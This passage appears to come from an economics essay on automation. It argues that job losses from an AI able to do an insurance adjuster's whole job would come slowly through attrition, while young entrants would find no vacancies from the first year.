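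Employment would change more slowly than any of these dates suggest if employers continued to reduce staff mainly by not hiring. Suppose an insurer had a system that could do an adjuster's whole job, hired no new adjusters, dismissed nobody, and lost a tenth of its remaining adjusters each year to retirement and other jobs. It would still employ half of them six and a half years later. Young people would find no vacancies from the first year, which is also when the shortage of trained successors in Ide's model would begin.
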